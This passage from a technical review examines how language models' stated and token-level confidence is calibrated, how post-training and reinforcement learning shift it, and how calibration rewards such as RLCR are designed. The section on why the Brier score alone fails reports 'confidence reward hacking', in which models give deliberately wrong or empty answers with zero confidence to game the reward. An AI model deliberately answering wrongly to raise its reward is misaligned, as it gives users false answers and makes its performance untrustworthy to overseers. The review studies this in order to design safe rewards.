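| Rise in overconfidence per 10-point rise in difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Both groups answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain why one was overconfident by about 14 points and the other not at all. If the chat models' confidence is noisier, that would explain why it responds less to difficulty (the low b in the formula), but not why it is so high (the high a). The scale ran from 0 to 100% and accuracy was near the middle, so errors that raise confidence on hard questions and lower it on easy ones should roughly cancel out.

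One objection is that some models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check for this and found strong evidence of it in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of those from o3, all of which are reasoning models. They found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7, also a reasoning model, or for Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from the same developer. On the answers with no sign of memorization, Sonnet scored 54.3% with 52.7% confidence, and Haiku scored 52.7% with 79.7% confidence.

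Nine of the 11 models got more than 75% of the true-or-false questions right and were still overconfident, a result that Juslin and colleagues could not find in people. The comparison is imperfect because these questions were not a random sample of a defined set. On the same questions, o3 was 86% accurate and 83% confident, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 85% accurate and 99% confident.

The comparison can't show whether reasoning explains the better calibration, because the models also differ in size, design and training data. The "reasoning" and "chat" labels are a poor guide to how much each model reasoned. The two Claude "reasoning" models solved fewer than half of the logic puzzles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "chat" model, solved 97%.

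### People and models compared

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people and five models the same kind of yes-or-no reasoning questions, generated automatically from a database of facts so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. People got 66% right with 70% confidence. GPT-4o got 63% right with 94% confidence, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 63% right with 86% confidence. The models' accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%, but four of the five had an average confidence of 94% or 95%.

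When people said they were certain, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as the better models. They differed from the models in how they expressed doubt. For each 10-point drop in people's confidence, their accuracy fell by about 5 points, and when they said they were 50% confident, they were right 54% of the time. Random error would produce this pattern, because an unusually high or low rating is partly a mistake.

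For GPT-4o, a 10-point fall in confidence went with a fall of about 26 points in accuracy. Random error added to well-calibrated judgments can't produce this pattern, because it makes accuracy change less than confidence. GPT-4o's answers also varied little when the researchers repeated the experiment. Its confidence scores seem to have reflected some information about which answers were doubtful, but they stayed within a narrow range near the top of the scale. Rescaling the scores might therefore correct part of the problem.

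Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people and chatbots in five studies and found that the chatbots were not always more overconfident than people. When predicting American football results, people were right 60.6% of the time and expected 58.7%, while ChatGPT was right 66.4% of the time and expected 67.1%. The results on 22 hard trivia questions partly fit the difficulty view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, got 16.2 right and estimated afterwards that it had got 15.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the least accurate, got 9.8 right and estimated 16.5. But people also found the test hard, getting 11.5 right, and they were underconfident, estimating 9.7.

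In the study where people and ChatGPT were closest in accuracy, both had to guess what quick sketches showed. People recognized 12.4 of 20 and ChatGPT recognized 12.5. Beforehand, both expected to get about 13. Afterwards, people lowered their estimate slightly to 12.9, while ChatGPT raised its to 16.1. Both had found the same sketches difficult, so difficulty can't explain this gap. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from their experience of a task, such as how easily an answer came to them, and that chatbots lack this information.

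*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with Moore and Healy's results for people, using different questions because the originals were not available. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. In some medical tests it hardly changed. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that every model tested consistently gave confidence ratings above 80%, whether its answers were right or wrong.

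Xu and colleagues also changed a model's confidence without changing the questions. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet doctoral-level physics questions, ten at a time. Its calibration error was 65 points when it answered the questions and then estimated how many it had got right, but 17 points when it made the estimate without answering. Accuracy was about 25% both times. In another experiment, telling a model to answer as an expert raised its confidence and telling it to answer as a layman lowered it, with little effect on accuracy.

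Difficulty still has a large effect on overconfidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on a standard and a hard set of tasks, and all 12 were more overconfident on the hard set. The GPT model's overconfidence rose from 11 to 37 points, and the Claude model went from 2.5 points of underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence. But on the standard tasks, the GPT model's overconfidence almost disappeared when the researchers asked it to rate its ability instead of its confidence.

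This makes it risky to judge training by overconfidence alone. A model can look better calibrated just because it gets more answers right, as with Llama3-8B on school mathematics. To find out what training does to confidence, researchers need to compare versions of the same model on questions where the versions are about equally accurate.

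## Whether post-training destroys a model's sense of uncertainty or distorts its report

A model could become overconfident during post-training in two ways. It may lose the information that separated its reliable answers from its doubtful ones, or it may keep that information but express it in numbers that are too high, like a thermometer that reads too warm but still shows which of two days was colder. A simple formula can correct the second problem but not the first, so one way to tell them apart is to apply the formula and see what error remains.

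### Correcting confidence with one number

A common formula for making probabilities more or less extreme is

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ),

where *f* is the original probability, *t* is the corrected one, and *a* is a number chosen to fit past results. It is easier to follow in odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the formula raises the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 0.5, 9 becomes 3, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75%. Values of *a* below 1 pull probabilities towards 50%, and values above 1 push them away from it. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does AUROC.

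Mandel and Barnes applied this formula to the Canadian intelligence analysts' forecasts, which were too cautious. They tried values of *a* from 1 to 3, and 2.2 worked best, turning 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. The typical gap between the analysts' probabilities and the share of events that happened fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. This gap is the square root of the miscalibration term in the Brier score. The discrimination term stays the same, so the Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060.

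Mandel and Barnes also tried a version that used only the points on the analysts' own scale, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. The gap was then 4.6 points, which was almost as good. But this version turns forecasts the analysts were unsure of into certainties, and the logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty if even one of those were wrong. Both results also slightly overstate the improvement, because Mandel and Barnes chose *a* using the same forecasts they tested it on.

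The correction worked for the analysts because they were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, with an AUROC of 0.940. Researchers have to check AUROC as well as calibration to show that a model's ordering of sure and unsure answers has survived, because rescaling can produce good calibration without it. For example, if a model reports 99% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, the formula with *a* = 0.18 turns 99% into about 70%. The model is then well calibrated, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

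For language models, the usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. With two options, this is the same as the formula above with *a* = 1/*T*, so a temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. With more options, the new confidence also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options, so the ranking of questions by confidence can shift slightly.

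### How confidence changes from stage to stage

Concern about post-training goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Outside researchers couldn't examine GPT-4's intermediate versions, but they can examine those of open models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence by the token probabilities of the four answer options. The expected calibration error averaged 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the post-trained models with their usual chat format, although accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. When the post-trained models received the same plain prompt as the base models, the error was 0.19. So most of the increase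 came from changes in the network, and the rest came from the chat format.

This comparison treats post-training as one step. Moon looked at preference training alone, comparing versions from before and after it in four families of open models (Olmo 3, Olmo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points, with increases ranging from 6.4 to 13.5 points across the families. Accuracy fell by only half a point, so nearly all of the increase came from higher confidence.

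Moon then fitted a temperature to each version. The best temperature was higher after preference training in every family, rising from 2.19 to 3.57 in Olmo 3. With only two options, these temperatures would reduce a probability of 99% to 89% before preference training and to 78% after it. Once Moon had rescaled both versions, their calibration errors differed by at most 0.015. AUROC changed by at most 0.016. On these questions, preference training made the probabilities more extreme but left their order almost intact. This is good evidence that it distorted the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it.

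Three of the four families used much the same preference data, which narrows the evidence. The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The DPO loss is one explanation for the more extreme probabilities. Let *m* measure how far training has widened the gap between the preferred reply and the rejected one. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.127 when *m* is 2, 0.018 when it is 4 and 0.002 when it is 6. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the gap, even if the model has no information that would justify more confidence.

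Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested this explanation by capping *m*, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain. They gave Mistral-7B, a small model that had already been through post-training, up to ten passes of DPO on the same data, with and without the cap. They counted "confident errors", wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, on 22,267 short factual questions. After eight passes, the model trained with ordinary DPO made 2,409 confident errors and had 44% accuracy, while the model trained with the cap made 1,559 and had 48% accuracy.

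This is stronger evidence of a cause than Moon's comparison, because the data stayed the same and only the loss changed. But after a single pass, the counts of confident errors were 1,630 and 1,591, both close to the 1,615 the model made before DPO began. The cap mainly prevented damage from repeated training on the same pairs.

### Counting confident errors

Huang and colleagues also followed Tulu 3 through all its published stages. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. The last column below is calculated from their results.

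| Stage | Right answers at 95% confidence or more | Wrong answers at 95% confidence or more | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 1,450 | 63 | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 2,950 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | about 4,740 | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | about 5,480 | 852 | 13% |

The number of confident errors grew more than thirteenfold, but confident right answers nearly quadrupled, so the error rate among confident answers only about tripled. That is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on a 95% threshold, but it doesn't show that the model lost information. Making all probabilities more extreme would also push more right and wrong answers over a fixed threshold.

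Preference training does not seem solely responsible, since the table also shows the error rate doubling during supervised fine-tuning. In a second model family, however, the number of confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and its uncertainty about wording lowered the average token probability, so the fall probably had little to do with better calibration. Comparisons between training stages can therefore be misleading if answer length changes.

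Huang and colleagues report that post-training multiplied confident errors by 10 to 35 in five pairs of base and post-trained models. The exact size of the increase is doubtful because their accuracy figures conflict. In the main results, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B falls from 55% to 46% after post-training, but in a breakdown by question set, it rises on both sets. Both versions show a large increase in confident errors.

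### What reinforcement learning adds

The earlier two-answer example suggested that a correctness-only reward should push token probabilities up. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. The model's average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from a 2024 competition. Their averages over five mathematics tests are less straightforward.

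| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

After reinforcement learning, calibration error fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence, because accuracy rose by 11 points. To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues also measured the error only in groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy. By that measure, the model became more overconfident in its token probabilities, where the error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but less overconfident in its stated confidence, where the error fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

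The model was badly calibrated on mathematics before this training began. This need not contradict the good calibration of base models, because the "base" in this paper is Qwen3-8B, an assistant that had already been post-trained. Competition mathematics also requires long reasoning, which was associated with worse calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments.

When several replies are correct, a model rewarded only for correctness earns the same reward whether it puts all its probability on one of them or divides it among them. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that this reward leads the model to put all its probability on one correct reply, but their argument shows only that the model could do so without losing reward.

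*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares three kinds of further training, using the same data, on Qwen3-4B, a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. It measures confidence by the token probability of the chosen label or, for open-ended questions, by P(True), and averages the results over seven tests.

| Further training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
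|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. But both slightly reduced calibration error compared with the starting model, which the researchers attribute to better accuracy, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The experiment is stronger evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair confidence after reinforcement learning than it is that more reinforcement learning makes confidence less reliable.

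Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as text prediction, so it again rewards the model for giving each label its true probability. For open-ended questions, the researchers trained the model on its own correct answers. This raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with the data set lowered it to 83.1%.

The repair made the model's confidence much more useful in a system that looks up documents whenever confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the system looked up documents for only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

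It is less clear whether the model recovered a lost sense of uncertainty or learned a new one. Rescaling can't raise AUROC, so the model must have gained some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the training data covered all seven tests and included practice at judging answers, so the improvement may be specific to those tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning isn't a dependable remedy either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 12 confidence measures in six models on three data sets and found that results could change considerably from one pass through the training data to the next. One more pass lowered a score for how well confidence ranks answers by as much as 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

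### Where rescaling cannot help

Stated confidence is the clearest case of a poor ordering. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, its AUROC after GRPO was 0.532, so the model's percentages were little better than random at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling them could lower their average without making them informative. The same model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749, so the network still had information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it showed in the percentages.

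Ma and colleagues argue that corrections made after training don't work because reinforcement learning has distorted the model's internal representation. As evidence, they report that a small separate network trained to predict whether answers were right had a calibration error of 0.271 and an AUROC of only 0.575. But the network may just have been a poor predictor, since the token probabilities were better on both measures without any correction. Rescaling those probabilities would have been a fairer test.

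The ordering can also depend on when researchers measure it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. One copy learned from a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), another received a reward based only on correctness, and the third wrote its own attempts while the larger model supplied target probabilities for each token (distillation).

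Li and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence just before it began to reason predicted which problems it would solve. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. The AUROC was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. A value below 0.5 means that the model trained with reinforcement learning tended to be more confident about problems it would get wrong.

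Rescaling with a positive *a* can't correct a reversed order. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.68, so the information had not disappeared, but anyone who didn't know to reverse them would be misled. The scores also depend on the first token of the reply, which may reflect how the model usually begins an answer more than how hard the problem is.

Reinforcement learning made confidence misleading at the start of the reasoning but more useful at the end. Li and colleagues had each model attempt every problem many times and took the most common answer. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, this gave an accuracy of 57.4%, which rose to 62.8% when they counted only the tenth of its attempts with the highest confidence at the end of the reasoning. The same filter made almost no difference to the original model's accuracy and lowered that of the other two models by about five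 points.

Confident errors on factual questions are harder to correct. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues tried five methods that need no retraining, such as asking the model to review its answer or sampling ten answers and comparing them. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. Asking the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of them, but it also removed about a third of the confident right answers.

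They also measured uncertainty by how much repeated answers differed in meaning. The AUROC of this measure was 0.78 for base models and 0.51, close to chance, for post-trained ones. The second figure may not apply to the models' answers in general, because the surrounding analysis concerns answers with at least 95% confidence, and repeated samples of such answers rarely differ in meaning, even when they are wrong.

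Calibration can even improve while a model's confidence gets worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that calibration error and Brier score improved but AUROC fell during reinforcement learning that included a reward for accurate confidence.

### More confidence in the model's own replies

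Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models stated about 18 points more confidence in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own. The difference was 16 points with P(True), and 27 points when the models chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the three differences were smaller, at 11, 8 and 22 points.

Part of the effect on multiple-choice questions could come from the method, because the models had to rate each of the four options as if it were their own answer, including options they would never have chosen. But the effect also appeared on school mathematics problems without answer options, where it ranged from 10 to 20 points.

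Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so in the second.

Some wrong answers received a confidence close to zero when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared to be the model's own. The network was the same for both prompts, so it had enough information to reject these answers. This suggests that the higher confidence was a distorted report.

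It also suggests an easy correction, showing the model its answer as if the user had written it and then asking for a rating. Compared with the usual arrangement, this lowered calibration error by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The experiment tested only finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training produces the effect or whether base models also have it.

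### Internal signals of not knowing

Researchers can also look for uncertainty inside the network. A method called the logit lens converts the activity at each of a language model's layers into a provisional prediction of the next token. Huang and colleagues used it on Mistral-7B to compare right and wrong answers with a final confidence of at least 95%. In both cases, the prediction stayed uncertain through roughly the first 85% of the layers and then quickly settled on one token.

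They conclude that confident errors give no early warning. But the comparison makes this result more likely by including only answers on which the model ended up nearly certain, so it can't show whether the middle layers contain useful signs of doubt about other answers.

The same analysis tested whether the correct answer was available to the model when it gave a wrong one. In confident errors, the first token of the correct answer was the model's top choice only 3.8% of the time, and in more than a third of cases it ranked below 50th. The base model's rate was similar, at 4.1%, so post-training doesn't seem to have hidden correct answers that the base model would have given. But a model may still represent its own uncertainty when the correct answer isn't available to it.

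Anthropic's researchers found a signal of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When a user asks a question, some of the model's internal features are active by default and promote a reply saying it can't answer. If the question is about a well-known person, features that respond to familiar names suppress these default features, and the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features, the model made up facts about a person who did not exist.

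This finding suggests how a model can have a working signal of ignorance and still give a confident wrong answer. If the model recognizes a person's name but lacks the fact in question, familiarity with the name may still switch off the refusal. The signal depends on that familiarity, which is only a rough guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

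## Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

If a model has information about which of its answers are doubtful, developers can reward it for reporting that information accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Its reward is a correctness-only reward minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence.

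### How RLCR works

The model reasons about a question and gives an answer. It then writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and states its confidence, *c*, as a number between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and −*c*² if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.5, it is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.

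If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model earns on average

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating the true probability *p* that its answer is right, which here earns an average reward of *p*². The reward still favors better answers, because an honest report earns an average of 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and only 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

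Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They trained a second copy with a reward for correctness only, and tested both copies on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

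| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other six: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere, but it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 without it, and accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% without it. On other subjects, the error was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 without it, and accuracy was 50.9% with RLCR and 52.5% without it.

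The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the correctness-only model was never trained to state a percentage. The researchers got one by adding an unfinished sentence about confidence to the end of its reply. They also tested a stronger alternative, a separate model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other six sets, not far behind RLCR. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR on mathematics (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but not on other subjects. This method also requires running two large models instead of one.

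The written analysis accounts for little of the improvement. When the correctness-only model wrote the same kind of analysis before giving its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. RLCR worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, reducing the HotpotQA error from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Why the Brier score alone fails

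It might seem simpler to reward the model with the Brier score alone, as one would score a weather forecaster. But a forecaster can't change the weather, whereas a model that rates its own answers can make sure that an answer is wrong. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns, on average,

0.6 × (−0.4²) + 0.4 × (−0.6²) = −0.24.

A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. The model in the earlier forecasting experiment could safely train on the Brier score because it was predicting outside events.

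Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier score as its only reward. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero but its calibration was perfect.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that a model may do it on only some questions. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty in RLCR to improve calibration, the average reward for an honest report becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. The model then does best by trying the questions it will probably get right and deliberately answering the others wrongly. If the developer replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, the model should deliberately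 give a wrong answer whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
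| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

But a reward that allows hacking doesn't always lead to it. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy fell to almost zero under both hackable rewards in the table. On another math set, the double penalty made almost no difference, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. Damani and colleagues found similarly mixed results with the logarithmic score. It made a model stop attempting a guessing game completely, but on HotpotQA the model still attempted the questions and reached 59.5% accuracy. They suspect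 that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model.

### How to tell whether a reward is safe

Tan and colleagues call a reward safe if it meets three conditions. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. The model must get the highest average reward by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. When it reports that probability, its average reward must be higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

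The last condition comes down to a simple check. Let *R*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer and *W*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. A model that reports honestly earns

*V*(*p*) = *pR*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*W*(*p*).

If *p* rises slightly, the model's report changes too, but that small change doesn't affect the average reward because the report was already the best one. *V* changes only because right answers become a little more common and wrong ones a little rarer, so it rises at the rate *R*(*p*) − *W*(*p*). A right answer must therefore never earn less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Because *R* rises with confidence and *W* falls, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so checking the condition there is enough.

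RLCR just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. The Brier score alone fails, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. RLCR with the double penalty also fails. The logarithmic score fails more badly, because the loss for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Developers can fix this by giving the logarithmic score a small weight and not allowing confidence values very close to 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues found no sign of hacking when they used a suitably small weight.

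### From overconfident to underconfident

Under a safe reward, a model does best by reporting its true probability of being right, but the reward can still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Tan and colleagues use this difference to order rewards from those that should leave a model relatively overconfident to those that should leave it relatively underconfident. RLCR is in the middle because it penalizes both equally. The reward they call the Brier-log hybrid is at the underconfident end. It gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

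The table gives the average reward, calculated from the reward formulas, that a model would lose by stating 90% or 50% confidence instead of 70% when its answer has a 70% chance of being right. "Overconfidence" and "Underconfidence" are the names of two families of rewards, each with an adjustable setting.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
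| Overconfidence, setting 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence, setting 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence, setting 4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The trained models mostly followed the predicted order. On one mathematics set, the correctness-only model was the most overconfident, and the model trained with the "Overconfidence" reward at setting 1,000 was only slightly better. The models trained with RLCR and with the hybrid were well calibrated. Tan and colleagues found a similar trend on other data and with two other small models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to put its reply in the required format.

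These results don't show that the asymmetry caused the differences in confidence, because the rewards at the overconfident end are also much weaker, as the table shows. At setting 1,000, correcting the model's confidence in either direction would barely have raised its reward. If a model starts out overconfident, a weak reward will leave it that way. A better test would compare rewards that are equally strong but asymmetric in opposite directions, or start from an underconfident model.

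Rewards at the cautious end may also reduce accuracy. On the easier DeepMath problems, the model trained with the hybrid got 33% right, compared with 53% for the correctness-only model and 51% for RLCR. One possible explanation is that the hybrid gives very little reward for answers that are unlikely to be right. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under a correctness-only reward. Deliberate wrong answers are a less obvious explanation, because the hybrid passes the test for a safe reward.

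### Averaging the penalty over many thresholds

Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty rule with a single confidence threshold, below which the model should abstain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train a model on this rule directly. They stated a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and penalized wrong answers accordingly. The model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was. It abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

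They then had the model state a confidence and used it to work out whether the model would have answered or abstained at every possible threshold. A stated confidence of 0.6 counted as answering at all thresholds up to 0.6 and abstaining at all higher ones. At each threshold *t*, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1 and an abstention scored 2*t* − 1. This is the rule Moon tested, on a different scale. The reward was the average score over all thresholds.

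With a confidence of 0.6, the model answers at 60% of the thresholds. The other 40% have an average of 0.8, so abstaining at them earns 0.6 on average. A right answer therefore earns

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84,

and a wrong one earns −0.6 + 0.24 = −0.36. These are exactly the rewards that RLCR gives at a confidence of 0.6, and the two methods agree at every other confidence too.

This also shows why a model scores best by stating its true probability of being right: only that probability leads to the better choice between answering and abstaining at every threshold. If the model has a 60% chance of being right but states 80%, it counts as answering at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, where abstaining would score higher on average. If it states 40%, it counts as abstaining at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, where answering would score higher on average.

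The thresholds can have any weights, as long as each has some weight. Tan and colleagues prove that all safe rewards have this form, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers. Choosing a reward therefore means deciding which thresholds matter most. Averaging Kalai and colleagues' original penalties with equal weights gives the Brier-log hybrid. Under those penalties, a wrong answer loses 99 points at a threshold of 0.99, so the highest thresholds have a large influence and the hybrid penalizes overconfidence heavily.

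Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the equally weighted reward. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.22 after correctness-only training, and its AUROC was 0.96 instead of 0.88. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, its calibration error was 0.18 instead of 0.56. GPT-5 had a slightly lower calibration error on BeyondAIME without this training, but its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the small model. However, the two models made different mistakes. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the small model 40%, and a stronger model's errors may be harder to spot.

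As part of ordinary training, PPO, the algorithm Wu and colleagues used, trains a second network called the critic to predict how much reward a reply will earn. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and less for a wrong one, the critic's prediction amounts to a probability of being right. The critic had an even lower calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.06, and the model didn't need to state its confidence.

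### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding correctness and calibration together makes the two goals conflict, and they prove this for an overconfident model that is somewhat more confident in its right replies than in its wrong ones. Training that makes the right replies more common also raises the model's average confidence, which was already too high. Training that lowers its average confidence makes its confident replies, which are more often right, less common.

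This is consistent with the proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and honesty. The proof describes the best behavior a model could reach, while Ma and colleagues describe how training moves the model toward it. Their argument also concerns a model's average confidence across all its replies to a question, whereas RLCR scores the confidence stated in each reply. A model can therefore learn to state lower confidence without changing its answer.

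Their remedy, DCPO, splits each reply into the answer with its reasoning and the stated confidence, and gives each part a separate reward that affects only how the model writes that part. The reward for the first part is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For the confidence, the model tries each question several times, as in GRPO, and the target for each attempt is a weighted average of that attempt's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of all attempts that were right. If two of eight attempts are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.625 for a right attempt and 0.125 for a wrong one.

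The confidence reward is based on the plain distance from the target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. In this example, a model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would earn the most reward by stating 0.125, the more common target, although its chance of being right is 0.25. The method still worked well in practice. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B over five mathematics tests.

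| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only, no confidence requested | 60.4% | – |
| Correctness-only, confidence requested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

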